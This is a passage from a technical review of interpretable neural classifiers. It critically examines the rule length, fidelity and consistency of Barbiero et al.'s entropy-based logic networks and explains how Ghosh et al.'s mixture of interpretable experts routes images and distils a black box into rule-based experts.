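| V-Dem | 89.88 / 3.10 | 85.45 / 30.20 | 91.21 / 145.70 | 67.08 / 5.40 |
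| MNIST | 99.62 / 50.00 | 99.74 / 47.50 | 99.79 / 1,352.30 | 65.64 / 96.90 |
| CUB-200 | 95.24 / 3.74 | 89.36 / 45.92 | 96.02 / 8.87 | 76.10 / 15.96 |

Brevity is the network's strongest result. On every dataset except MNIST its rules average fewer than four terms, well under the nine that Barbiero and colleagues think a layperson can handle. The rule for the grey catbird is

grey under-tail ∧ grey belly ∧ black crown ∧ ¬black primary colour

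One AND of this kind is enough to identify a species because all photographs of a species have the same concept labels. The rule needs only enough of these labels to rule out the other 199 species, and it can omit the features a birdwatcher would name. The rule for the black-billed cuckoo is "grey leg AND brown crown", which doesn't include the bill.

The rule lists produced the most accurate rules on all four datasets, even without tuning. Their lead ranges from 0.2 points on MNIST to 3.7 on MIMIC-II. Their formulas for patients and political regimes were far too long to read, but their rules for birds averaged 8.87 terms, within the nine-term limit, so a user who wants accurate rules for birds might reasonably prefer them. However, training a rule list on birds and extracting its rules took about 265,000 seconds, or three days, on a laptop with a graphics card, compared with 172 seconds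 for the entropy-based network.

Barbiero and colleagues' own measurements don't support their description of the network as only slightly slower than decision trees. The tree took 8 seconds for birds and 0.06 seconds on MIMIC-II, where the network took 23 seconds. Still, the network took no more than three minutes on any of the four tasks, so the difference would rarely matter in practice.

The comparison of lengths is somewhat unfair to trees and rule lists, because it requires every rule to be in DNF. A rule list applies its rules in order, so a later rule counts only if all the earlier ones failed. In DNF each of those failures becomes an explicit condition, which is how a problem with ten digits can produce a formula of 1,352 terms. Similarly, a tree's first test appears once in a diagram but in every AND of its DNF. The original list or diagram would have far fewer terms. However, some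 of the tree's tests would be hard to interpret in any format, such as one for even digits that checks whether the score for "nine" is below 0.00002.

Length alone also says little about the network's own 50-term rule on MNIST. The rule for "even" has five ANDs, one for each even digit, and each AND mentions all ten digits. The AND for zero is

zero ∧ ¬one ∧ ¬two ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬four ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬six ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬eight ∧ ¬nine

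Each image shows exactly one digit, so a person could write the rule for even as "zero or two or four or six or eight". The extraction procedure doesn't use that fact. It treats combinations missing from the data as "not even", and it can't merge any of the ANDs, because each pair differs in two concepts. The long and short formulas disagree only when the digit recogniser scores more than one digit above 0.5. If "two" and "three" both score above 0.5, for example, the short formula accepts the image as even, while the long rules for odd and even both reject it.

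Barbiero and colleagues call this the only extracted rule that matches the correct formula, which they write as a chain of exclusive ORs. All three versions are equivalent on images with exactly one recognised digit. In Ciravegna and colleagues, a mu network produced another rule, "not one, three, five, seven or nine", which also has five terms.

On the bird dataset, the rules' F1 score of 95.24% and the network's accuracy of 92.95% measure different things, so they don't show that the rules classify birds better than the network. Accuracy measures how often the network picks the right species out of 200, while the F1 score measures how well each species' rule answers a separate yes-or-no question.

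### Fidelity

A decision tree or rule list has a fidelity of 100% by construction, because the model predicts with its rules. For the two kinds of neural network, Barbiero and colleagues measured how often the extracted rules agree with the network on held-out data:

| Dataset | Entropy-based network | Psi network |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.11% | 51.63% |
| V-Dem | 90.90% | 69.67% |
| MNIST | 99.63% | 65.68% |
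| CUB-200 | 99.86% | 77.34% |

The psi network's rules describe it much less accurately than the entropy-based network's rules describe that network, even though the psi network was supposed to be more transparent because every neuron has its own formula. A likely reason is that the psi network's extraction rounds every neuron's output, so errors can build up from layer to layer, while the entropy-based network's extraction rounds only the concepts and the final answer.

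Barbiero and colleagues conclude that their approach comes very close to a white-box model. That is hard to accept for MIMIC-II, where an unfaithful explanation could do the most harm. If a hospital printed the rule next to each prediction, the two would contradict each other for about one patient in five. The published rules show how this can happen:

recovery ↔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬cancer

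death ↔ cancer ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal intravenous fluids on day one)

A middle-aged stroke patient without cancer satisfies neither rule, while an elderly patient with abnormal fluids but none of the three diseases satisfies both. The network predicts one outcome for each patient, so at least one rule must fail to match its prediction. Extracting a separate rule for each class does not prevent these gaps and overlaps.

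The 99.86% on birds is also weaker evidence than it looks. Barbiero and colleagues don't say how they combined the results for the 200 species. If they averaged the agreement on each species' yes-or-no question, a rule that rejects every photograph would score about 99.5%, and the 0.14% disagreement would equal more than a quarter of the number of photographs of one species.

### Consistency across folds

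*Consistency* measures how similar the rules from the five folds are, by counting how often the same concepts reappear.

| Method | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based network | 28.75% | 46.25% | 100% | 35.52% |
| Decision tree | 40.49% | 72.00% | 41.67% | 21.47% |
| Rule list | 30.48% | 73.33% | 100% | 42.86% |
| Psi network | 27.62% | 38.00% | 96.00% | 41.43% |

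Barbiero and colleagues rank the rule lists as the most consistent, "closely followed" by their own network. The gap is close only because of MNIST, where the network automatically gets a perfect score because a rule that mentions all ten digits cannot vary. On the other three datasets, the network averages 37%, behind rule lists at 49% and trees at 45%.

From its description, the score seems to be the average share of folds in which a concept appears. If so, its minimum is 20%, when each concept appears in only one fold. The score of 28.75% for MIMIC-II would then mean that a typical concept in the rules appeared in only one or two of the five folds. The training sets for any two folds share about three quarters of their patients, so fairly small changes in the set of patients were enough to produce a different rule.

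The rule "recovery means no liver disease, no stroke and no cancer" shows that these three features are useful together for prediction, but not that they matter more than the 87 it leaves out. If the data had been split into different folds, a doctor looking for a medical finding might have read a rule about other conditions. This matters because Barbiero and colleagues suggest that extracting logic from accurate networks could lead to scientific discoveries or disprove existing theories.

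V-Dem has a similar problem. For non-electoral democracies, the network and the rule list both produce rules that mention free elections, elected officials and civil society participation. The network's rule adds equal access to power and an equal distribution of resources, while the rule list's adds freedom of association and freedom of expression, among others. On average, rules from the two methods are about equally accurate, so a political scientist can't use accuracy to choose between them. The labels also come from V-Dem's own higher-level indices, so both rules describe how some indices relate to another rather than what makes a country democratic.

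The mu network of Ciravegna and colleagues, which deletes whole concepts at the input, produced more consistent rules than the entropy-based network on MIMIC-II (71.43%) and birds (76.92%). On MIMIC-II, its rules also had higher fidelity (88.37%) and accuracy (71.84%), while its classification accuracy was about the same. Its rules were longer, at 15.8 terms for MIMIC-II and 14.65 for birds, which may explain some of the gain in consistency, since rules that mention more concepts have more chances to overlap. Even so, keeping rules very short, as the entropy-based network does, seems to reduce their quality, at least on MIMIC-II. On V-Dem, the mu network's rules were longer but slightly less consistent.

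### Twelve settings on V-Dem

Barbiero and colleagues tested 12 combinations of temperature and penalty strength on V-Dem. Network accuracy was between 94.05% and 94.86%, and rule accuracy was between 85.53% and 90.15%.

The main V-Dem results used one of these combinations, a temperature of 5 with a penalty of 10⁻⁵. Their rules averaged 3.10 terms and an F1 score of 89.88%, while the same setting in the grid gave 1.60 terms and 88.04%. Repeating the experiment changed the rule length by 1.5 terms, almost as much as it varied across the whole grid, from 1.6 to 3.3. Differences between settings can't be told apart from differences between runs, so the grid doesn't show which temperature or penalty gives shorter rules.

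### Reuse on graphs and text

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* applies the entropy-based network to graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules. An existing tool first finds the parts of each graph that mattered for a prediction. The system then groups similar parts into concepts, and the entropy-based network learns to reproduce the graph network's predictions from these concepts.

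One test used 1,000 artificial graphs that could contain a house, a grid and a wheel. A graph belonged to class 1 if it contained exactly two of these shapes. The entropy-based network agreed with the graph network on 96% of test graphs. Its formula wrongly assigned graphs with all three shapes to class 1, but this was an accurate description of the graph network, which had misclassified every such graph in the training data. (The 96% compares two networks. It is not the fidelity of the formula.)

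Other members of the LEN family have been used in similar ways. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues, 2023) used one of these, the mu network, to explain cancer predictions from graphs of cells in breast tissue. For one invasive tumour, the explanation kept two of the 19 concepts present in the image, and one of the two grouped cells that were probably dividing.

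In *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (2022), Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues changed the words of an input text to find a less noisy rule for each prediction. They compared these rules with LIME, a common method that scores how much each word influenced a prediction. People in their survey found the logical explanations more useful and user-friendly than LIME's scores. The survey tested the explanations on readers directly, whereas Barbiero and colleagues inferred readability from the number of terms.

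## The mixture of interpretable experts of Ghosh et al.: how a black box is divided into rule-based parts

The entropy-based network has one list of relevant concepts per class, so its rule for a species relies on the same few attributes in every photograph. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that this is too rigid. They hypothesize that an ordinary trained classifier, or *black box*, contains several simple models, each valid for a different part of the data, so one rule per class would be too few to explain it.

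Their method extracts these simple models from the black box one at a time. Each is an *expert*, a small entropy-based network that handles some of the images and explains its predictions with rules. An uninterpretable network called the *residual* handles the images that no expert covers. They call the set of experts a *mixture of interpretable experts* (MoIE) and the procedure "route, interpret, repeat".

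### Different rules for the same species

*Route, Interpret, Repeat* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint on the same method, gives the bay-breasted warbler as an example. Three experts each handle some photographs of this species. Their rules all include a striped back, but one adds a grey leg, another a solid belly pattern and the third a multicoloured back. When the team used a single entropy-based network instead, its rules for this species contained the same concepts for every photograph.

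A DNF rule can list alternatives, so a single network could in principle describe several kinds of warbler. However, all the alternatives must use concepts that passed the same relevance cut-off for the class, while separate experts can each have their own set of concepts.

The experts' rules could differ even if the black box doesn't contain several models. Ghosh and colleagues used the same 108 bird concepts as Barbiero and colleagues. Since the concept labels don't vary within a species, only differences in the predicted scores can make a second AND clause necessary. Two networks could also use different concepts by chance, because many bird attributes overlap. Training several experts on the same photographs would show how much their rules differ by chance.

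### Reading concepts from a finished classifier

Koh and colleagues trained their networks with concept labels, but here the black box has already learned to classify images from class labels alone. Ghosh and colleagues split it into two parts:

f⁰(x) = h⁰(Φ(x))

Φ turns the image x into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that summarises the image, and h⁰ turns the embedding into a class. Ghosh et al. use standard image networks, such as ResNet-101 and a vision transformer, as the black boxes in their experiments. Φ stays frozen from now on, and a new function t learns to predict the concepts from the embedding.

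When the images have concept labels, t is a classifier trained on them. Such labels exist for the bird images, for a dataset of 50 animal species with 85 attributes, and for chest X-rays, whose labels come from software that extracts findings from radiologists' reports.

For datasets without such labels, Ghosh and colleagues borrow a technique from the *post-hoc CBM*, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced in 2022. A post-hoc CBM reads concepts from the embeddings of a trained black box and predicts the class from them with an interpretable classifier. To find a concept, the technique needs only some example images that show it and some that don't. A linear support vector machine, a standard algorithm for separating two groups, finds a flat boundary between their embeddings. The vector q at right angles to this boundary is the concept's direction, and the concept's value for a new image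 x is

c = ⟨Φ(x), q⟩ / ‖q‖²

Here ⟨Φ(x), q⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖q‖² is the sum of the squared entries of q. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, q is (2, 1). An image with the embedding (3, −1) gets a value of (6 − 1)/5 = 1, and one with the embedding (−1, 1) gets (−2 + 1)/5 = −0.2.

The example images can come from another dataset. To classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, the team took eight concepts, such as irregular streaks, from a separate collection of labelled lesions. The method can therefore be used on data without concept labels, but the resulting concept values are harder to turn into truth values because they can be negative or greater than 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 has no obvious meaning.

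With either technique, the experts receive only concepts that t predicts with an accuracy or comparable score above 0.7 on validation data.

### Routing an image

Each expert gᵏ has its own *selector* πᵏ, a small neural network that reads the concept values c and outputs a number between 0 and 1. During training, this number is the probability that an image reaching the selector goes to its expert. With the remaining probability, the image moves on towards the next selector. The probability that an image ends up at expert k is therefore

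πᵏ(c) × (1 − π¹(c)) × … × (1 − πᵏ⁻¹(c))

Suppose there are two experts, and for some photograph the first selector outputs 0.3 and the second 0.8. The training procedure divides the photograph's weight between the two experts and the residual:

| Part of the model | Calculation | Weight in training | Role at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | None |
| Expert 2 | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 | Makes the prediction alone |
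| Residual | 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.14 | None |

At test time, the photograph goes only to the first expert whose selector outputs at least 0.5, which is expert 2 here. The other parts of the model have no influence on the prediction.

Switching from shared weights in training to a single choice at test time can have odd effects. If both selectors output 0.49, the experts together receive 74% of the photograph's training weight, yet the residual handles the photograph at test time. Raising the first selector's output by 0.01 would send it to expert 1 instead.

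The method extracts rules only from the experts, not from the selectors, which are ordinary neural networks. A user can therefore see the rule an expert used to identify a warbler without learning why the selectors sent the photograph to that expert. The routing could in principle be explained in terms of concepts too, because the selectors take concepts rather than pixels as input.

### Training an expert to imitate the black box

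The procedure works in iterations. Iteration k starts with a black box fᵏ⁻¹, which is the original classifier f⁰ in the first iteration, and trains the selector πᵏ and the expert gᵏ together. The earlier selectors stay fixed. For one image x with concept values c, the loss is

Lᵏ = ℓ( fᵏ⁻¹(x), gᵏ(c) ) × πᵏ(c) × (1 − π¹(c)) × … × (1 − πᵏ⁻¹(c))

The first factor, ℓ, measures the expert's error, and the rest is the probability that the image reaches the expert. An expert therefore learns mainly from the images it will handle.

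The error ℓ relies mostly on *distillation*, a technique for training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. It has three terms:

ℓ = α T² KL + (1 − α) CE + λ [ H(β¹) + … + H(βʳ) ]

KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the expert's class probabilities are from the black box's, and CE (cross-entropy) measures how far they are from the true label. The last term is the entropy penalty of Barbiero and colleagues, summed over the r classes. The constant α is 0.9 or 0.99 in the experiments, so most of the training signal comes from the black box. This fits the goal of explaining the black box, because training mainly on labels would not teach the expert to reproduce the black box's mistakes.

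T is the distillation temperature, a different constant from the temperature of the entropy layer. The method divides both networks' outputs by T before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the black box gives a photograph scores of 10 for crow, 5 for raven and 0 for gull. Without the division, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and almost zero. With T = 10, the value used for birds, they are 51%, 31% and 19%. The expert can then learn that the black box scored raven higher than gull.

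Distillation compares only outputs, so an expert that reproduces the black box's probabilities perfectly may compute them differently. Its rules therefore describe the black box's behaviour, not its internal workings. Ghosh and colleagues note that other interpretable models could replace the entropy-based network as experts.

### The coverage constraint

A selector that minimised only the error would choose a few easy images and leave the rest. To prevent this, Ghosh and colleagues adopt the training method of SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in option to reject inputs, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019. It sets a minimum for the selector's *empirical coverage*, the average of its outputs over all m training images:

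ζ(πᵏ) = [ πᵏ(c₁) + … + πᵏ(cₘ) ] / m ≥ τᵏ

The user chooses the target τᵏ. Subject to this constraint, the selector and expert minimise the *selective risk*, which is the average of Lᵏ over the training images divided by the coverage. An invented example with three photographs in the first iteration shows how it works:

| Photograph | Expert's error ℓ | Selector output π¹ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
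| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.69 |

The coverage is 1.8/3 = 0.6 and the selective risk is 0.69/1.8 = 0.38, compared with an average error of 0.87 if the expert had to handle all three photographs. Choosing only photograph 1 would lower the risk to 0.1, but it would also lower the coverage to 0.33, which would not meet a target of 0.6.

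In practice, the constraint is a penalty of λₛ × (τᵏ − ζ)², added to the risk whenever coverage is below the target. For birds, λₛ is 32 and each expert's target is 0.2, so the penalty is 0.08 at a coverage of 0.15 and 0.32 at a coverage of 0.1. Coverage above the target brings no reward.

The selective loss makes up half of the total. The other half is an auxiliary loss, which measures the expert's error on all training images regardless of the selector. Ghosh and colleagues include it because an expert that concentrated on its share of the images from the start could overfit to the wrong ones before learning useful features.

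### What the coverage target is a fraction of

A target of 0.2 applies to the selector's average output over the entire training set, including images that earlier experts have already taken. It therefore doesn't mean that the expert takes 20% of all images, or 20% of the images that earlier experts left over. In the routing example, the same photograph adds 0.3 to the first selector's total and 0.8 to the second's, so it counts as 1.1 photographs across the two.

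This explains why the published targets can add up to more than 1:

| Task and black box | Targets for the successive experts | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (both black boxes) | 0.2 for each of six experts | 1.20 |
| Animals (ResNet-101) | 0.4, 0.35, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.35 |
| Skin lesions (Inception) | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.20 |
| Fluid around the lungs (DenseNet-121) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 | 0.95 |

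The formula also lets later selectors meet their coverage targets without covering any new images. If expert 1 has almost certainly taken an image, the factor 1 − π¹ brings the image's weight for expert 2 close to zero, so the image barely affects the second expert's risk. It still counts fully towards the second selector's coverage, so the second selector can lower its risk by giving high outputs to images that will almost never reach it.

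A high average selector output also doesn't guarantee that an expert receives images at test time. A selector that output 0.4 for every image would exceed a target of 0.2, but its expert would never make a prediction because no output reaches 0.5. Measuring how many images the experts actually cover requires routing the images and counting them.

Chest X-rays raised a different problem, because few of the images show any given disease. Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning*, found that early experts tended to cover every diseased image, regardless of differences between subgroups of patients. They therefore gave each class its own coverage target, equal to the overall target times the class's share of the data, and measured coverage within each class. If 3% of images show the disease and the overall target is 0.6,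 the expert must cover at least 58% of the healthy images but only 1.8% of the diseased ones. The low minimum leaves room for later experts to specialise in subgroups of the disease, but it doesn't prevent an early expert from covering more of the diseased images.

### The residual becomes the next black box

Once the expert is trained, the procedure computes what it failed to reproduce:

rᵏ = fᵏ⁻¹(x) − gᵏ(c)

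In the chest X-ray version, Ghosh and colleagues specify that this is a difference of logits (unbounded class scores). A new network fᵏ = hᵏ(Φ(x)) then learns to output this difference. Its training weights each image by the probability that no expert so far has taken it. In the routing example, this weight is 0.7 after the first iteration and 0.14 after the second. To save computation, the method retrains only the last layers hᵏ and keeps Φ frozen.

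The new network becomes the black box for the next iteration, where another selector and expert divide it in the same way. After the last iteration, the final residual classifies the images that no expert covers, using their embeddings alone.

The use of a difference has an awkward consequence that the papers don't discuss. At test time, the prediction for an uncovered image comes from a later expert or the final residual, and the scores of the earlier experts are not added back. Suppose the scores for a photograph that expert 1 doesn't cover are as follows:

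| | Crow | Grey catbird |
|---|---|---|
| Original black box | 4 | 1 |
| Expert 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 1 |

The black box and the expert both favour crow, but a network that reproduced the difference between their scores exactly would choose catbird. The problem would disappear if experts gave nearly equal scores to all classes on the images they don't cover. The auxiliary loss discourages this because it trains every expert on all images. In later experts, the small weight on the true labels offers some protection.

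Ghosh and colleagues repeat the procedure until the experts cover at least 90% of the images (85% in the February 2023 preprint) or the final residual's accuracy falls below 70%. They set the accuracy limit because an expert distilled from a poor black box would be unreliable. They also stop if an expert covers too few images to train it properly. These rules led to six experts for birds, four or six for animals, depending on the black box, and three for detecting fluid around the lungs.

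### A rule for one image

An expert is an entropy-based network, so one could extract a single DNF rule per class from it, as Barbiero and colleagues do. Ghosh and colleagues instead look for a short rule for each image. The search uses the expert's *attention weights*, their term for how relevant the entropy layer makes each concept to each class. It works as follows:

1. The expert predicts a class from all the image's concept values.
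2. The search keeps the concepts whose attention for that class is at or above the 99th percentile and sets all the others to zero.
3. The expert predicts again from this reduced list.
4. If the prediction has changed, the search lowers the percentile by one and tries again.
5. Once the original prediction returns, the search joins the kept concepts with AND, putting NOT in front of those that are absent.

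With 108 bird concepts, the 99th percentile keeps only one or two, and each step down adds about one more. The search always ends, because at the lowest percentile every concept is included and the expert must repeat its original prediction. But the search doesn't limit the rule's length, so a difficult image can get a rule with dozens of terms.

In an invented example, an expert looks at a photograph and predicts "crow". These are the four concepts with the highest attention for that class, and the expert's prediction each time the search lets in another one:

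| Concept added | Value in the photograph | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 1 | blackbird |
| Curved beak | 0 | blackbird |
| Black beak | 1 | crow |
| Long tail | 1 | not needed |

The rule for this photograph is

black wing ∧ ¬curved beak ∧ black beak

The example also shows a weakness in the test, because setting a concept to zero marks it as absent, not unknown. Adding "curved beak" changed nothing because its value was already zero. The rule includes the NOT because the concept has high attention for crows, but the search never tested whether a curved beak would change the prediction. Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so adding an absent concept can have a small effect, but the test is still poor.

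The same problem affects the concepts that the search leaves out. The search shows that the kept concepts are enough for the expert to predict "crow" when all other concepts are absent. But a real bird has many other attributes, and some could lead the expert to predict a different species. A second photograph could therefore satisfy the whole rule and still get a different prediction from the same expert.

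The rules are also only partly specific to each image. The attention weights are fixed after training, so an expert adds concepts in the same order for every photograph that it assigns to a given species. The rules for two such photographs can differ only in how many concepts they include and which of those are negated. Larger differences, such as those between the warbler rules, require different experts.

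### Local rules and class-level rules

A rule for one image is a *local* explanation and makes no claim about other images. Barbiero and colleagues report rules that describe a whole class, and their procedure checks these on validation data. A local rule is not checked this way. It matches the expert's prediction on its one image by construction, so the match is no evidence that the rule is faithful to the expert on other images.

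A row of Barbiero and colleagues' empirical truth table also explains a single image, but it includes every concept above the relevance cut-off. The percentile search is meant to keep only as many concepts as the expert needs.

Local rules can serve as building blocks for a class-level rule. In the February 2023 preprint, the team joined the rules for individual photographs of a species with OR, separately for each expert. If an expert has the rules "black wing AND black beak" for one crow and "black wing AND long tail" for another, the combined rule is

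(black wing ∧ black beak) ∨ (black wing ∧ long tail)

This accepts any bird with black wings and a long tail, including birds the expert would assign to another species and birds its selector would never send to it. A complete description of how the model recognises crows would need every expert's rules and the conditions under which each selector chooses its expert.

### How the residual differs from that of the hybrid post-hoc CBM

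A post-hoc CBM also has a hybrid version with an uninterpretable residual. According to Ghosh and colleagues, this residual learns from the whole dataset and corrects the interpretable classifier's mistakes, so that the two together match the black box. In the mixture of experts, the residual learns mainly from the images the experts don't cover and isn't meant to correct the experts.

When the crow's wing looks pale in strong sunlight, the concepts point to a catbird. In the hybrid, the residual can use other evidence in the embedding to correct the answer to crow, but the concepts then don't explain the prediction. In the mixture of experts, if a selector sends the photograph to an expert, the answer remains "catbird", and the rule shows the user that the prediction relied on a grey wing. If the photograph goes to the residual, the answer may be right, but the user gets no rule.

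The hybrid's uninterpretable part can therefore affect any prediction, while the mixture's handles only a minority of images, about 10% if the procedure reaches its coverage goal. The mixture is clearer for a user who needs to know which predictions come with a usable explanation, but nothing in it corrects an expert's mistakes.

The difference also matters for interventions. In the hybrid, the residual bypasses the concepts, so it can still favour the wrong species after a user has corrected the wing colour. An expert in the mixture predicts from the concepts alone, so the correction acts directly on its prediction. But the selectors take the same concepts as input, so a correction can also change the routing. Setting "black wing" to 1 might raise the first selector's output from 0.3 to 0.6 and send the crow to expert 1, which relies on different concepts. If instead both selectors' outputs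 ended up below 0.5, the residual would make the prediction, and any further correction would matter only if it sent the crow back to an expert.

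## What the mixture of interpretable experts achieved

In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues concluded that dividing a black box into rule-based experts does not compromise its performance. Their main evidence is the experts' score on the images they cover, which exclude up to a tenth of each test set. On the complete test sets, the experts and the residual together scored two to five points below the black box on all seven tasks.

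### Accuracy on seven tasks

Two tasks use the bird photographs and two use AwA2, the dataset of 37,322 animal photographs. For each dataset, the black box is a ResNet-101 in one task and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of image network, in the other. Another task uses HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images. For the ISIC task, the team tested the black box trained on HAM10000 on lesions from a different collection. The last task is detecting effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays.

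The figures for birds and animals are accuracies. The medical figures are AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. All are averages over five random seeds.

| Model | Birds, ResNet | Birds, ViT | Animals, ResNet | Animals, ViT | HAM10000 | ISIC | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
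| Black box | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | – | – | 0.79 |
| Sequential CBM, entropy-based | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 | – | – | 0.79 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.77 | – | 0.88 | – | – | – | 0.76 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Post-hoc CBM, entropy-based | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
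| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM, entropy-based | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Experts only | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Share of images covered | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Experts plus residual | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

("Entropy-based" means that an entropy-based network replaces the usual task predictor. A concept embedding model describes each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score.)

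On birds with ResNet-101, the experts' 0.86 leaves out the tenth of the images that no expert covers, and these are the hardest ones. Every other model in the table had to classify them too, so the comparable figure for the mixture is 0.84. The two figures also imply an accuracy r for the residual:

0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × r = 0.84, so r ≈ 0.66

Rounding may have shifted each published figure by up to 0.005, so r could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.76. The same calculation gives an r of about 0.47 for animals with the vision transformer. The calculation doesn't work for the medical tasks, because AUROC compares pairs of images rather than averaging over single images.

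The residual's low accuracy may be due to the images it receives, since the original black box also did badly on them when Ghosh and colleagues tested it. This suggests that the selectors single out images that are hard to classify by any method, not just hard to describe with concepts. It also means that the experts lose more accuracy than the difference between 0.86 and 0.88. If the black box is also right on 66% of the hard tenth of the bird images, it must be right on about 90% of the rest, where the experts are right on 86%.

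The comparison with the entropy-based post-hoc CBM best tests whether several experts are better than one, because that model also extracts its concepts from a trained black box but has a single entropy-based network. The mixture with its residual scores nine points higher on ISIC, five on effusion, four on birds with ResNet-101, and one each on birds with the vision transformer and animals with ResNet-101. It scores two points lower on HAM10000 and on animals with the vision transformer, even though it can pass difficult images to an uninterpretable network and the single network can't. The comparison therefore gives good evidence that some tasks need more than one rule-based model, but no such evidence for the others.

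The entropy-based hybrid matches or beats the mixture with its residual on all seven tasks. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the hybrid's residual, which corrects the interpretable part's mistakes. Choosing the mixture therefore lowers accuracy by up to four points, but means that most predictions don't use the uninterpretable network.

The mixture's largest lead, 19 points over the sequential CBM on birds with ResNet-101, probably overstates its advantage, because two comparisons suggest that Ghosh and colleagues trained that sequential CBM poorly. It reached an accuracy of 65%, whereas the sequential CBM of Koh and colleagues reached about 76%, even though the ordinary network they compared it with was weaker than the black box here. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a CBM that passes only zeros and ones to its task predictor, and it reached 78% even though rounding the scores discards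 information.

### Why the same predictor scored 71% and 93% on birds

Barbiero and colleagues reported an accuracy of 92.95% for the entropy-based network on birds, but Ghosh and colleagues measured only 71% when they used it as the task predictor of a sequential CBM. Much of the set-up was the same:

| | Barbiero and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 108 | The same 108 |
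| Hidden neurons per class | 10 | 10 |
| Temperature of the entropy layer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Strength of the entropy penalty | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Image network | ResNet10, trained from scratch | ResNet-101, pretrained on a large general image collection |
| Accuracy of the image network alone | 93.10% | 88% |
| Accuracy with the entropy-based network | 92.95% | 71% |

The two teams' image networks already differed by about five of the 22 points. The other 17 points appeared when Ghosh and colleagues put concepts between the image and the species, a step that barely lowered accuracy for Barbiero and colleagues. The metric can't explain the gap, because both teams measured plain accuracy, and neither can the choice of concepts or the settings of the task predictor.

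The cause is probably the concept scores rather than the entropy-based network. In Barbiero and colleagues' experiments, a random forest, a psi network and a rule list also reached 91% to 92% from the same scores, so the scores must have nearly determined the species. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the standard task predictor did even worse than the entropy-based network. When they switched to a vision transformer, the entropy-based CBM rose from 71% to 88%.

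A small network trained from scratch beat a much deeper, pretrained one by five points, which is odd. One possible explanation is that the ResNet10's training data included test photographs, which Barbiero and colleagues don't rule out. A network that had memorised those photographs could output the typical concepts of each species almost perfectly, which would explain both the 93.10% and the tiny loss from using concepts. Nothing in their paper confirms this, though, and Ghosh and colleagues may have trained the sequential CBM poorly, which could account for part of the gap.

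The data splits are unclear too. Ghosh and colleagues say they used the training and validation splits shared by Barbiero and colleagues, who describe five-fold cross-validation rather than one fixed split. Until someone trains both concept predictors on the same photographs and tests them on the same held-out ones, neither 71% nor 93% is a reliable measure of the entropy-based network's performance on this dataset.

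### How long the rules are

The rules for individual images are often too long to read, especially with ResNet-101 as the black box. One ResNet expert used about 80 of the 108 concepts on average to explain photographs of rhinoceros auklets, while a vision transformer expert used six. For weasels, a ResNet expert used about 80 of the 85 animal attributes, while a vision transformer expert used three.

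Ghosh and colleagues' example warbler rules come from the vision transformer, and even its rules vary widely in length. One of its experts needed an average of 25 concepts to explain an Arctic tern, and another needed 58. A white-throated sparrow took about 65. These are all well over the nine-term limit, whereas Barbiero and colleagues' bird rules averaged fewer than four terms.

The ResNet experts used the same entropy settings as Barbiero and colleagues, so their longer rules may come from the percentile search, which adds concepts until the expert repeats its original prediction. If so, the experts' predictions depend on many more concepts than a four-term rule would show.

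### Tests of the chosen concepts

Ghosh and colleagues ran three tests to find out whether the concepts with the highest attention weights matter. The *completeness score*, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how much of the black box's accuracy a set of concepts can recover. To calculate it, the team measured how similar an image's embedding is to the direction of each chosen concept. They then trained a small network to rebuild the embedding from these similarities and gave the result to the black box's final layers. The score is

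η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the black box − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means the concepts recover all of the black box's accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. With ten bird concepts and the vision transformer, the mixture scored 0.9 and the entropy-based post-hoc CBM scored 0.75. Since the black box has an accuracy of about 0.92 and guessing among 200 species gives 0.005, these scores correspond to accuracies of roughly 0.83 and 0.69.

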